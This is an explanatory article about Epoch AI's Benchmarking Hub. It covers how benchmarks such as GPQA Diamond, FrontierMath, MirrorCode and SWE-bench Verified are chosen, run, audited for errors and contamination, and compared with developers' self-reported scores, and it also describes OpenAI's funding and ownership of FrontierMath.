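# Epoch AI's Benchmarking Hub: independent testing of frontier AI models

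## What the hub is and how it chooses its benchmarks

Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on how much computing power goes into AI models, what the models cost and what they can do. Its Benchmarking Hub, a free public website opened on 27 November 2024, records how leading models perform on tests. Epoch's staff run some of the tests themselves, take other results from outside sources, and publish all the results as charts and downloadable tables.

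A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it gets right. Benchmarks become less useful through saturation, when the leading models all score near the maximum and the test no longer distinguishes them. Another problem is contamination. If a benchmark's questions or answers appear in the text a model learned from, the model can score well from memory. Epoch has therefore had to keep replacing its tests, and in two years it has gone from school competition problems to weeks-long programming jobs and unsolved mathematics.

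### The launch and the three kinds of score

The hub launched with two benchmarks, GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5. GPQA Diamond has 198 doctoral-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, so random guessing scores about 25%. MATH Level 5 is the hardest part of MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems. In the launch announcement, Epoch AI (2024) said it started the hub because the field often relied on AI companies' claims about their own models, and an outside party could offer an independent view by running standard tests on every company's models.

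The hub holds three kinds of scores. Internal runs are tests that Epoch carries out itself, with consistent settings across models. External results come from a benchmark's leaderboard or another primary source, and Epoch relies on the benchmark's makers to check submissions. Developers publish self-reported scores for their own models, and Epoch uses these mainly for older benchmarks.

Epoch AI chooses benchmarks differently depending on whether it runs them itself or uses external results. According to the hub's FAQ, it began with GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 because they were convenient to run, not yet saturated, and often used by researchers and practitioners. For external results, it looks for benchmarks that best capture economically valuable real-world work, have rigorous evaluation and a wide following, and would be too expensive to run in-house. Exam-style tests, with short questions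 that each have one right answer, tend to be cheaper to run than tests that resemble paid work, so in the hub's early form Epoch had the most control over the least realistic tests.

Epoch also prioritizes models. To follow the state of the art, it starts with leading releases from the main laboratories, and it says it often adds results on the day a model comes out. It then turns to the best open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download), models from outside the United States, and models for which it has an estimate of the computing power used in training. The hub is therefore a better record of frontier models than of mid-range ones. Epoch tests only versions tuned to follow instructions. It also needs access to a model to run its own tests, so it has not run any on Google's PaLM, which it lists as deployed only internally.

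### From school competitions to unsolved problems

MATH Level 5 became less useful early on because scores were nearing the maximum. Epoch also warned that many developers had trained their models further on mathematical material that may overlap with the benchmark. Epoch added Mock AIME 2024–2025, a set of harder problems in the style of an American high-school contest, and then its own benchmark, FrontierMath.

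FrontierMath consists of several hundred original problems from most major branches of mathematics. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate level to exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student, and Tier 4 is research-level. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, with funding from OpenAI, and Epoch has published only twelve of them. The model being tested may reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short Python function that returns its answer. A program can grade that answer without human judgement.

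When Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4. An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had scored below 10% on Tier 4 at the start of that year, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Later in 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave a self-reported score of 98% on Tier 4, which leaves about one of the tier's current 43 problems unsolved.

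By then Epoch had begun to build a different sort of benchmark, including MirrorCode, which tests long programming jobs. METR, which measures how well AI systems carry out complex tasks on their own, funded MirrorCode and developed it jointly with Epoch, as Rein (2026) notes in *MirrorCode*. The model receives the documentation of an existing command-line program and a working copy that it can run but cannot look inside. It must write a new program that produces exactly the same output, including on hidden tests. Tom Adamczewski, the Epoch engineer behind the benchmark, said in an Epoch AI podcast that the design is appealing because the same set-up works for a ten-line utility and for software with millions of lines, so the makers can increase the difficulty almost without limit.

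The finished benchmark has 25 target programs. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reported that Claude Opus 4.7 led with 56% when the benchmark was released in the summer of 2026, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600. Epoch AI describes how Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch believes a human engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks, but Adamczewski said in the podcast that such figures are guesses with no timing data behind them. There is better evidence for the trend in scores. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the release as putting the leading models of a year earlier at about 30%.

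Contamination is a concern because the target programs are open source and models have probably read their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorised code and found that models rebuilt several programs that showed no sign of memorisation and failed on others that did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to be the main reason the models succeed, though Epoch does not rule out that it helped. Three of the 25 programs remain private.

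By August 2026 Epoch was choosing benchmarks by the questions they might answer. The questions in Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) include whether AI can move from narrow tasks to whole jobs, whether it can do AI research, whether it improves with practice, and whether it can produce new ideas. EBR-bench addresses the question about practice by having a model play a long strategic board game repeatedly. Models played passably from the start but had shown little or no learning from one game to the next.

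To address the question about new ideas, Epoch turned to unsolved mathematics problems. It first piloted a set of research problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, which it introduced in *FrontierMath: Open Problems*. On 1 September 2026 it launched FrontierMath Erdős. Paul Erdős (1913–1996) posed many hundreds of problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them, 652 of which were still unsolved at the time. Bloom picked 68 of these that he considered difficult and significant. AI companies had already solved some Erdős problems, but Epoch objected in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) that they disclosed little about how many problems they had tried or how much they had spent. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, therefore gave every model the same problems and budget.

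Each model gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, only an offline library of mathematics papers and some software. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. At launch, a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 solved none. All the failed attempts ran out of budget.

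Epoch made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and varied set-ups, and reported them separately from the score. The model solved its original two problems in all ten attempts at them, each time for under $300, so the 3% was not luck. It also solved three more problems, at $363 to $1,384 per solution. Another 172 attempts on the remaining problems all failed. A higher limit would thus have raised the score somewhat, but the model could not solve most of the set at any budget Epoch tried. The total bill exceeded $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the official run.

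The Lean requirement also lowers scores, because a model could have the right idea but score zero for failing to formalize it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, the proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

By 29 October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems, many through an OpenAI release that month of more than 700 proofs. These outside solutions do not count as benchmark scores because they did not follow the protocol. But they do show that the 3% score, which came from one model under one budget, was a poor guide to what AI would achieve within two months. No model that Epoch had tested by then had training data recent enough to include the solutions, but later models will. To avoid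 this contamination, Epoch plans to compare those models only on problems still open when their training data ends.

### How much saturation matters

Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch's benchmarking team, thinks people are too pessimistic about saturation. In the podcast with Adamczewski, he pointed out that models at the level of GPT-4 saturated the easier language tests, and that the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, saturated several mathematics tests. Each time, people devised harder ones. GPQA, which dates from late 2023, took about two years to saturate, even with the arrival of reasoning models. Burnham added that even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite fact. Adamczewski argued that new benchmarks cost more as AI improves, but that knowing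 what AI can do also becomes more important. If every other benchmark were saturated, Adamczewski said, the one that was not would be extremely valuable.

Later events support part of this. Epoch did find harder tests, and MirrorCode's makers learned something unexpected about long programming jobs from many of its early tasks, which models saturated during development. But the two years that GPQA lasted now seem long for a benchmark. Anthropic's models went from under 10% to 88% in about half a year on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which was meant to test the limits of human expertise.

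A saturated benchmark still shows that models can do a certain kind of task, but it cannot show which of two models is better or how fast the best ones are improving, which is what the hub exists to track. Replacing the test makes it possible to rank models again but interrupts the record of improvement over time. This is one reason Epoch combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

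Keeping benchmarks hard also tends to make them less realistic. Tasks that stay hard and that a computer can still grade tend to have an exact specification, such as "reproduce this program's output" or "prove this statement", while most work is vaguer. In a discussion of METR's own tests under the LessWrong post *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, someone replying from METR's side conceded that the MirrorCode tasks had turned out less representative of METR's existing task suite. Burnham's optimism that hard benchmarks will continue to exist is convincing, but it is less convincing on whether they will measure the same thing from one year to the next.

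### The FrontierMath audit

A low score can mean that the problems are hard or that the answer key is wrong, and FrontierMath turned out to have many errors. At its launch, Epoch estimated from second reviews of a sample that about 1 problem in 20 contained an error. *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*, from the finance site Value the Markets, gives the original estimate as 7% to 10%, but the actual error rate was far higher than either figure.

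The changelog of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch found faults in two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. For one problem, the grading software had failed to credit correct answers from five configurations of OpenAI models. The other problem was stated incorrectly. Epoch regraded or reran the affected models and adjusted their scores. On 11 May, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* disclosed that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were valid and promised a full human review before it released new scores.

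The human review ended with a higher share. On 12 June Epoch released version 2 and put the proportion of problems with errors at 42%. It described the errors as small but critical. Most problems survived with a correction:

| | Version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Version 2 | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

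Scores rose for all models and their ranking stayed similar, as one would expect if a faulty problem mostly costs a point to every model able to solve it. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports the same pattern in Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of AI agents. Of its 89 tasks, 28 had defects, and fixing them raised scores by up to 12 percentage points but barely changed the order of the 19 agents.

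Comparisons between models on the old FrontierMath are therefore still fairly reliable, but estimates of how much of it AI could solve are not. If most of the errors made the expected answer impossible to reach, even a perfect mathematician would have scored not far above 58%, and some of the benchmark's apparent difficulty came from its errors. The corrections cannot explain all of Anthropic's improvement on Tier 4, however. Even if Opus 4.5's score of under 10% came from the old version and the model deserved credit for all twelve corrected problems, it would have scored about 40%, less than half of Fable 5's score.

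### Benchmark Reviews

In autumn 2026 Epoch extended this kind of scrutiny to other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 8 October, introduced Benchmark Reviews, an auditing initiative meant to provide a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. A reviewed benchmark receives one of three verdicts: verified, flawed, or not enough information.

In its earlier work of this kind, Epoch AI mainly judged benchmarks by their error rate, which it defines as the percentage of tasks that are incorrect, ambiguous or impossible to solve. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels that coding benchmark "Flawed", despite also giving an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of its tasks had errors. Epoch has kept the benchmark on the hub, so readers see the label together with the scores.

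## How Epoch produces a score and when two scores can be compared

Even on GPQA Diamond, the set of 198 science questions from the hub's launch and one of the simplest tests Epoch runs, a score depends on a series of choices by the tester.

### One run on GPQA Diamond

Epoch uses Inspect, an open-source program from the UK government that sends questions to a model, records the answers and grades them. For each question, the model receives the text, the four options and an instruction to reason step by step before answering, but no worked examples. Epoch leaves the system prompt (standing instructions that come before a user's message) empty. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Epoch uses the default set by each model's API, the interface through which other software reaches the model, so the temperature may differ between models.

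The model must give its final choice as "Answer:" followed by a letter. Otherwise it gets no points for the question, even if it picked the right option. Epoch AI's FAQ lists three models that, for this reason, scored below the 25% expected from guessing: Yi-34B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 at 15%, and open-mistral-7b at 13%. If Yi-34B-Chat got at least 25% right when it followed the format, it followed the format at most 60% of the time. Scores this low mostly reflect formatting and are a poor measure of how much science the models know.

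Epoch repeats the whole test 16 times for most models and reports the average. It publishes a log of each run with the prompt, the model's full response and the grading of every question. Readers must solve a CAPTCHA to open a log, which keeps out bots that collect training text. Epoch withholds the logs for MATH Level 5 because of copyright discussions, and for FrontierMath it shows only the few public problems. Outsiders can therefore check every answer behind a GPQA Diamond score, but only a few of the answers behind a FrontierMath score.

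Much of this openness dates from an overhaul on 7 February 2025, which Epoch described in *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025). Epoch published the question-by-question logs and the code for running and scoring the tests. It linked each result to the model's release date, its developer and, in some cases, an estimate of the computing power used in training. It also released a free Python library for querying the data. The published code only approximated what Epoch had run, but Epoch kept an internal record of the exact version behind each result and said it planned to publish that too.

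### How much of a score is chance

Epoch's charts show a margin of one standard error on either side of each score. The standard error measures how far a score would vary by chance if Epoch repeated the test with similar questions. For a single run it depends on the share of correct answers, p, and the number of questions, n:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

If a model gets 55% of the 198 questions right, the standard error of its score is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 198) ≈ 0.035, or about 3.5 percentage points.

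Sixteen runs produce 3,168 answers, and using that number for n would bring the standard error down to 0.9 points. But this would be a mistake, because all the runs use the same 198 questions. Some of the chance variation comes from the model, which may answer a question correctly in one run and wrongly in the next. The rest comes from the questions: the test's authors happened to write these 198 and not 198 others of the same kind, which might have suited the model better or worse. Repeating the test averages out only the first part. With K runs, the formula becomes:

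standard error = √((variance between questions + variance between runs / K) / n)

The variance between questions reflects how much the model's chance of success differs from question to question, and the variance between runs reflects how much its answers to the same question vary. If a model always gave the same answer to the same question, the variance between runs would be zero and more runs would not reduce the error. If it had the same 55% chance of success on every question, the variance between questions would be zero and 16 runs would reduce the error to 0.9 points.

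Real models fall in between. Epoch ran the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet 16 times and measured 55%, with a margin of 3 points, so the 15 extra runs removed only about half a point of error. Reducing the error much further would take more questions.

If two models each have a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 4.2 points. A gap would have to be about 8 points to be significant at the usual 95% level. This is a cautious rule, because both models answer the same questions, and questions that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other. The public logs make it possible to compare the models question by question, which can usually detect a smaller gap.

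### What has to stay the same

The standard error covers only chance. Two scores on a benchmark are comparable if the tester changed the model and kept everything else the same: the questions, prompt, settings, scaffold, budget, test environment and grading. The scaffold is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and runs it step by step. The connection to the model also has to work properly. Testers rarely manage all of this, so it helps to know which differences matter most. Epoch AI's study *Why benchmarking is hard* examines them one by one.

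The prompt now matters little on simple tests. Epoch compared four widely used testing packages and found that each had its own set-up for GPQA Diamond, with default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. A single run at 77% has a standard error of 3 points, and scores varied in this range even when Epoch kept the set-up the same. Prompts mattered more for older models, and they can still have a large effect on agentic tests, in which a model works through many steps using tools.

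On agentic tests, the scaffold matters most. Changing only the scaffold moved scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese open-weight model. Gaps this large can easily exceed the difference between two competing models. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, an earlier review for Epoch, Brand and Denain (2025) gave the example of GPT-4o, which scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. They also found that some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch's own scaffold at the time, and so failed the task.

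The test environment, such as the virtual machine in which a model writes and runs code, usually has a smaller effect, unless it is broken or lets the model cheat. For example, a model with web access may find the benchmark's answers online, so testers have to maintain a list of blocked sites. A program can check a multiple-choice answer or run software tests, but some benchmarks use a second AI model to grade answers or play the part of a user, and the choice of that model can also change scores considerably.

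The type of API can also affect scores. OpenAI reported gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer Responses API instead of the older Chat Completions format, which most providers support. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference between its own API and Chat Completions on tau-bench, a test with a simulated user. According to the hub's FAQ, Epoch uses Chat Completions to access OpenAI's models, so some of those models' scores may have been slightly too low.

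Scores for open-weight models are also harder to compare, because many companies host the same model and some do it badly. Epoch ran several of these models on GPQA Diamond through different hosts and found that results differed between hosts for every model. Some hosts refused requests because of traffic limits, and others returned empty answers or cut answers off below the advertised maximum length. In one case, the setting for low, medium or high reasoning effort never reached the model correctly, so it performed the same at all three levels. Hosts handled the newer GLM-4.6 noticeably worse than the established Qwen3.

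The problem is smaller on the hub than these results suggest, because Epoch normally resolves all failed requests before it reports a score there. In the experiment, it retried them up to three times and then marked the answer wrong. But hosts tend to fix their faults over time, so Epoch's release-day scores for new open-weight models deserve the most caution.

### How long a model may work

The token budget matters more now that tests are longer. Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and the budget limits how many it can use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested the budget's effect at the UK's AI Security Institute. They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI much larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit answers repeatedly. An attempt counted as a success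 if any of its answers was correct. In half of the attempts, the researchers also told the models whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
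| HealthBench (hard questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath result rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. The differences between generations may matter more than the average gain. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving at lower budgets, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A small fixed budget can therefore make a new model look closer to its predecessor than it is. McFadyen and colleagues recommend testing different generations with matched budgets over a wide range and reporting how the score changes with the budget.

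Token budgets are hard to match over time. The usual FrontierMath budget of 1 million tokens is ten times that of an earlier scaffold. If a tester raises the budget between two models, part of the apparent progress comes from the increase, unless the tester also reruns the old model with the larger budget.

For external results, readers often cannot tell what the tester held fixed. Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, rated well-known benchmark papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they describe their tests. Eight papers on agentic benchmarks averaged 0.38, and four on older question-and-answer benchmarks averaged 0.66. None of the eight gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the test environment. One person did all the rating in a single pass, so the exact averages are uncertain, but checking whether a paper reports cost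 takes less judgment.

### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified, for example, has 500 tasks from twelve public Python projects, nearly half of them from the web framework Django. A model receives a project's code as it was before a bug fix, along with users' description of the problem, and has to write a patch. Software tests then check that the patch solves the problem and breaks nothing that worked before. Brand and Denain cite estimates that an experienced engineer could finish about 90% of the tasks within an hour.

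Epoch runs 484 of the tasks because the other 16 do not work reliably on its machines. It calculated that leaving them out would move GPT-5 Mini's score on an outside leaderboard only from 59.9% to 59.8%. The difference could be at most 3.2 points, which would happen if a model solved all 484 tasks and none of the 16.

The standard scaffold is a simple loop in which the model takes an action, sees the result and gets a reminder of its remaining budget. The model can use up to 2 million tokens of new input and output, plus 20 million for rereading stored parts of its conversation. In practice, models reach these limits only when something goes wrong, such as getting stuck repeating themselves, so the budget probably matters little here.

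The bugs come from real projects, so the later history of each project's code contains the human fix. To stop models from looking it up, Epoch also deletes that history and blocks internet access.

On 12 February 2026, Epoch made a major upgrade to the scaffold, environments and token limits, and reran key models. Their scores rose significantly although the models had not changed. Epoch's default chart now shows only results from the new version. Anyone who compared a January score with a March one would have mistaken the effect of the upgrade for progress in AI, even though both scores came from Epoch and carried the same benchmark name.

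No explanation appears beside the benchmark's "Flawed" label on the hub, but published audits provide two likely grounds: faulty tasks and contamination.

In June 2025, Brand and Denain made Epoch's earlier estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated from that result. They considered the risk of contamination high because the projects and their fixes are public.

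OpenAI reached a harsher verdict eight months later, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, which is about 82 tasks, or at least 16% of the full benchmark. Many of the tests required a detail that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected correct patches. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of some tasks from memory.

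Faulty tests lower scores, while memorised fixes raise them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI had a competitive reason to retire the benchmark, since Anthropic's models had led it for most of its history, but OpenAI published examples that others can check. With the best scores then around 80%, a gap of a few points between leading models could have come from differences in what they had memorised.

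OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) it estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. This may help explain why a larger token budget raised scores so little on SWE-Bench Pro, since extra tokens cannot help a model pass a faulty test.

Software tests can also be too lenient. In March 2026, METR published a study of patches from Epoch's runs before the upgrade. It hired four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the twelve projects. They reviewed 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without being told which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had all accepted years before, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as the human standard and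 divided the models' approval rates by it, so a rate of 34% would count as 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was about 24 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the program or failed to fix the bug. GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of Anthropic's models, so two models with the same score could differ in how useful their patches are.

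The study is good evidence that a score of 60% does not mean a model can resolve 60% of a project's reported problems. It is weaker evidence about the models' limits, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise a patch after review. METR also found signs that the maintainers' approval rate was rising more slowly than the automated score, but this result disappeared when METR included only the models that were the best when released. The older scaffold is another limitation. METR guessed that it lowered both measures about equally, but did not test this.

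### One scaffold for all, or the best for each

To compare models, a tester can run them all in one standard scaffold. Any difference in score then comes from the models, including how well each one works with that scaffold. But developers train their models with particular tools, so a common scaffold may suit some models better than others. For example, DeepSeek's R1-0528 scored 33% with Epoch's tools in 2025 and 57.6% with a different scaffold in DeepSeek's own report.

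Running each model in the best scaffold available is a better way to measure the most that AI can do. That scaffold is often the developer's own product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, which is closer to what customers use. But the results are harder to reproduce, and a tester who keeps adjusting the scaffold for each model may tune it to the benchmark.

Epoch's standard scaffold for SWE-bench Verified includes file-editing tools in the styles of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which reduces the disadvantage for models from those two companies but may do less for others. Since February 2026, Epoch has also supported runs with Claude Code and Codex, and it lists those results under the name of the scaffold. The standard runs are the better basis for ranking models, because Claude Code and Codex are different products and the scores alone do not show how much of a gap between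 them comes from the models.

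## Developers' own scores and Epoch's independence

AI developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and they have a commercial reason to make those scores look good. Epoch runs some of the same benchmarks itself, so it can check whether developers overstate their results.

### Eight models on GPQA Diamond

Epoch AI made such a check on GPQA Diamond. For each of eight developers, it compared its own score for the best-performing model it had tested with the score the developer had reported. Mistral had not reported a GPQA score, so Epoch used an outside tester's figure that Mistral endorsed.

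Epoch then applied a z-test to each model, which expresses the gap in standard errors:

z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) / Epoch's standard error

A gap is significant by the usual 95% standard if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For GPT-5, z = (85.7 − 84.5) / 2.2 ≈ 0.55. The last column below gives the smallest gap that would have been significant, 1.96 times the standard error.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch's score (%) | Standard error | Gap | Smallest significant gap |
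|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 (outside tester) | 51.3 | 2.7 | −2.7 | 5.3 |

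None of the gaps is significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. It also found no sign that developers had inflated their scores by majority voting, in which a model answers each question many times and only its most common answer counts.

The test could easily have missed a small exaggeration, though. For any of these models, a developer could have reported a score three points above Epoch's without the difference being statistically significant. Six of the seven developers that reported their own scores gave a figure above Epoch's, and the average gap across the seven was 1.1 points. This is only weak evidence of bias, because if each developer's score were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, six or more of the seven would fall above it about one time in 16.

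The test is also more lenient than it needs to be. Part of Epoch's standard error comes from the choice of questions, but Epoch and the developers use the same questions. A comparison based only on run-to-run variation in scores could usually detect smaller gaps.

GPQA Diamond also involves no tools or scaffold, so close agreement on it is little evidence that developers' scores on agentic tests are accurate. It doesn't show that a developer's scores are reliable in general, either. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch's test, but *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". According to LeCun, the team used different models for different benchmarks. Each score could therefore have been accurate for some version of Llama 4 even if no single version achieved them all.

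Developers can also make a model look better without misreporting anything. Baack and colleagues (2026) argue that the benchmarks in public announcements are probably chosen from a larger set of internal tests, and that they highlight a model's particular strengths. Rerunning the published tests cannot reveal the results a company left out. The hub offers some protection because Epoch itself decides which benchmarks to run.

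### Three scores that did not match

Anthropic claimed 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while Epoch measured 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. The gap is more than three standard errors, so the model would have failed the z-test. Epoch left it out of the comparison because it included only one model per developer and used Opus 4.1 for Anthropic. Epoch attributes the gap to differences in settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not report their prompt and temperature. This explanation is plausible, since prompts affected older models more, but there is too little evidence to tell whether Anthropic's figure was too high.

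When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024, it reported a FrontierMath score of just over 25%, up from less than 2% for earlier models, according to Fortune (2025). On 18 April 2025, Epoch published its own score of about 10% for the version of o3 that OpenAI had released by then, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3*.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* reports that OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a more powerful scaffold, let the model compute for longer, or tested it on different problems. OpenAI may have used an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. But this difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers, and if all 45 problems were also in the newer set, they alone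 would have given o3 a score of 15.5%.

The model had changed as well. Candid.Technology reported that Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said OpenAI had optimised the released version for cost, speed and everyday usefulness. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a separate set of reasoning tests, also found that the released o3 performed significantly worse than the December preview. Most likely, then, OpenAI announced a score for a more powerful system than the one it later sold. Epoch's result does not show that the 25% was false, but anyone who took that score as a guide to the product would have been misled.

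GPT-5.1 is the clearest case of different test conditions. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) gives the model 76.3% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.1% on GPQA Diamond. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page gives 68% and 88%. The scores agree on the science questions but differ by about 8 points on the coding test, where Epoch's score would have a standard error of about 2 points from chance alone. GPT-5.2 shows a similar gap on the coding test, with 80% reported by OpenAI and 74% on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page.

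The scaffold is a more likely cause of the gap than the 16 tasks that Epoch leaves out, which are too few to explain it. OpenAI used its own scaffold, with a special tool for editing code, and changing the scaffold can shift scores on this benchmark by more than 8 points. If Epoch's 68% predates its February 2026 upgrade, that could also explain part of the gap.

A test by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit, supports this explanation. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, CAIS says it reproduced OpenAI's reported score for a later model, GPT-5.4, when it ran the model in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold.

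### OpenAI's role in FrontierMath

Epoch is not an AI developer, but the independence of its scores also depends on who arranges the test, who can see the questions and who pays.

Developers can hire Epoch to test their models. Google commissioned a study of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which set records of 29% on FrontierMath Tiers 1 to 3 and 10% on Tier 4. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities* discloses the commission and states that Epoch kept editorial control. Editorial control protects the content of the study, but a company can still commission tests only of models it expects to do well.

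FrontierMath's ownership is a more serious problem. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* describes the arrangement. The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot, and Epoch approached several potential funders before partnering with OpenAI. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owns them, and has the solutions to all but 50. Epoch may test any company's models on them and publish the results, but needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

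Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before the o3 announcement. On the day o3 was announced, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about OpenAI's role either. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to send problems by email or use online editors, to prevent leaks. Epoch's contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them and did not name the company.

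The dispute became public in January 2025 through a post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. It argued that contributors should have had the chance to consider whether their work might help make AI more capable. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the secrecy was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Besiroglu added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch had a held-out set OpenAI had not seen.

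Several commenters wanted OpenAI to put in writing its promise not to train on the problems. One of the contributing mathematicians doubted that this would help much, because outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI had kept the promise. Others objected that OpenAI could benefit without breaking the promise. Unlike its competitors, it could run the benchmark on many experimental models to find out which methods improved their mathematics.

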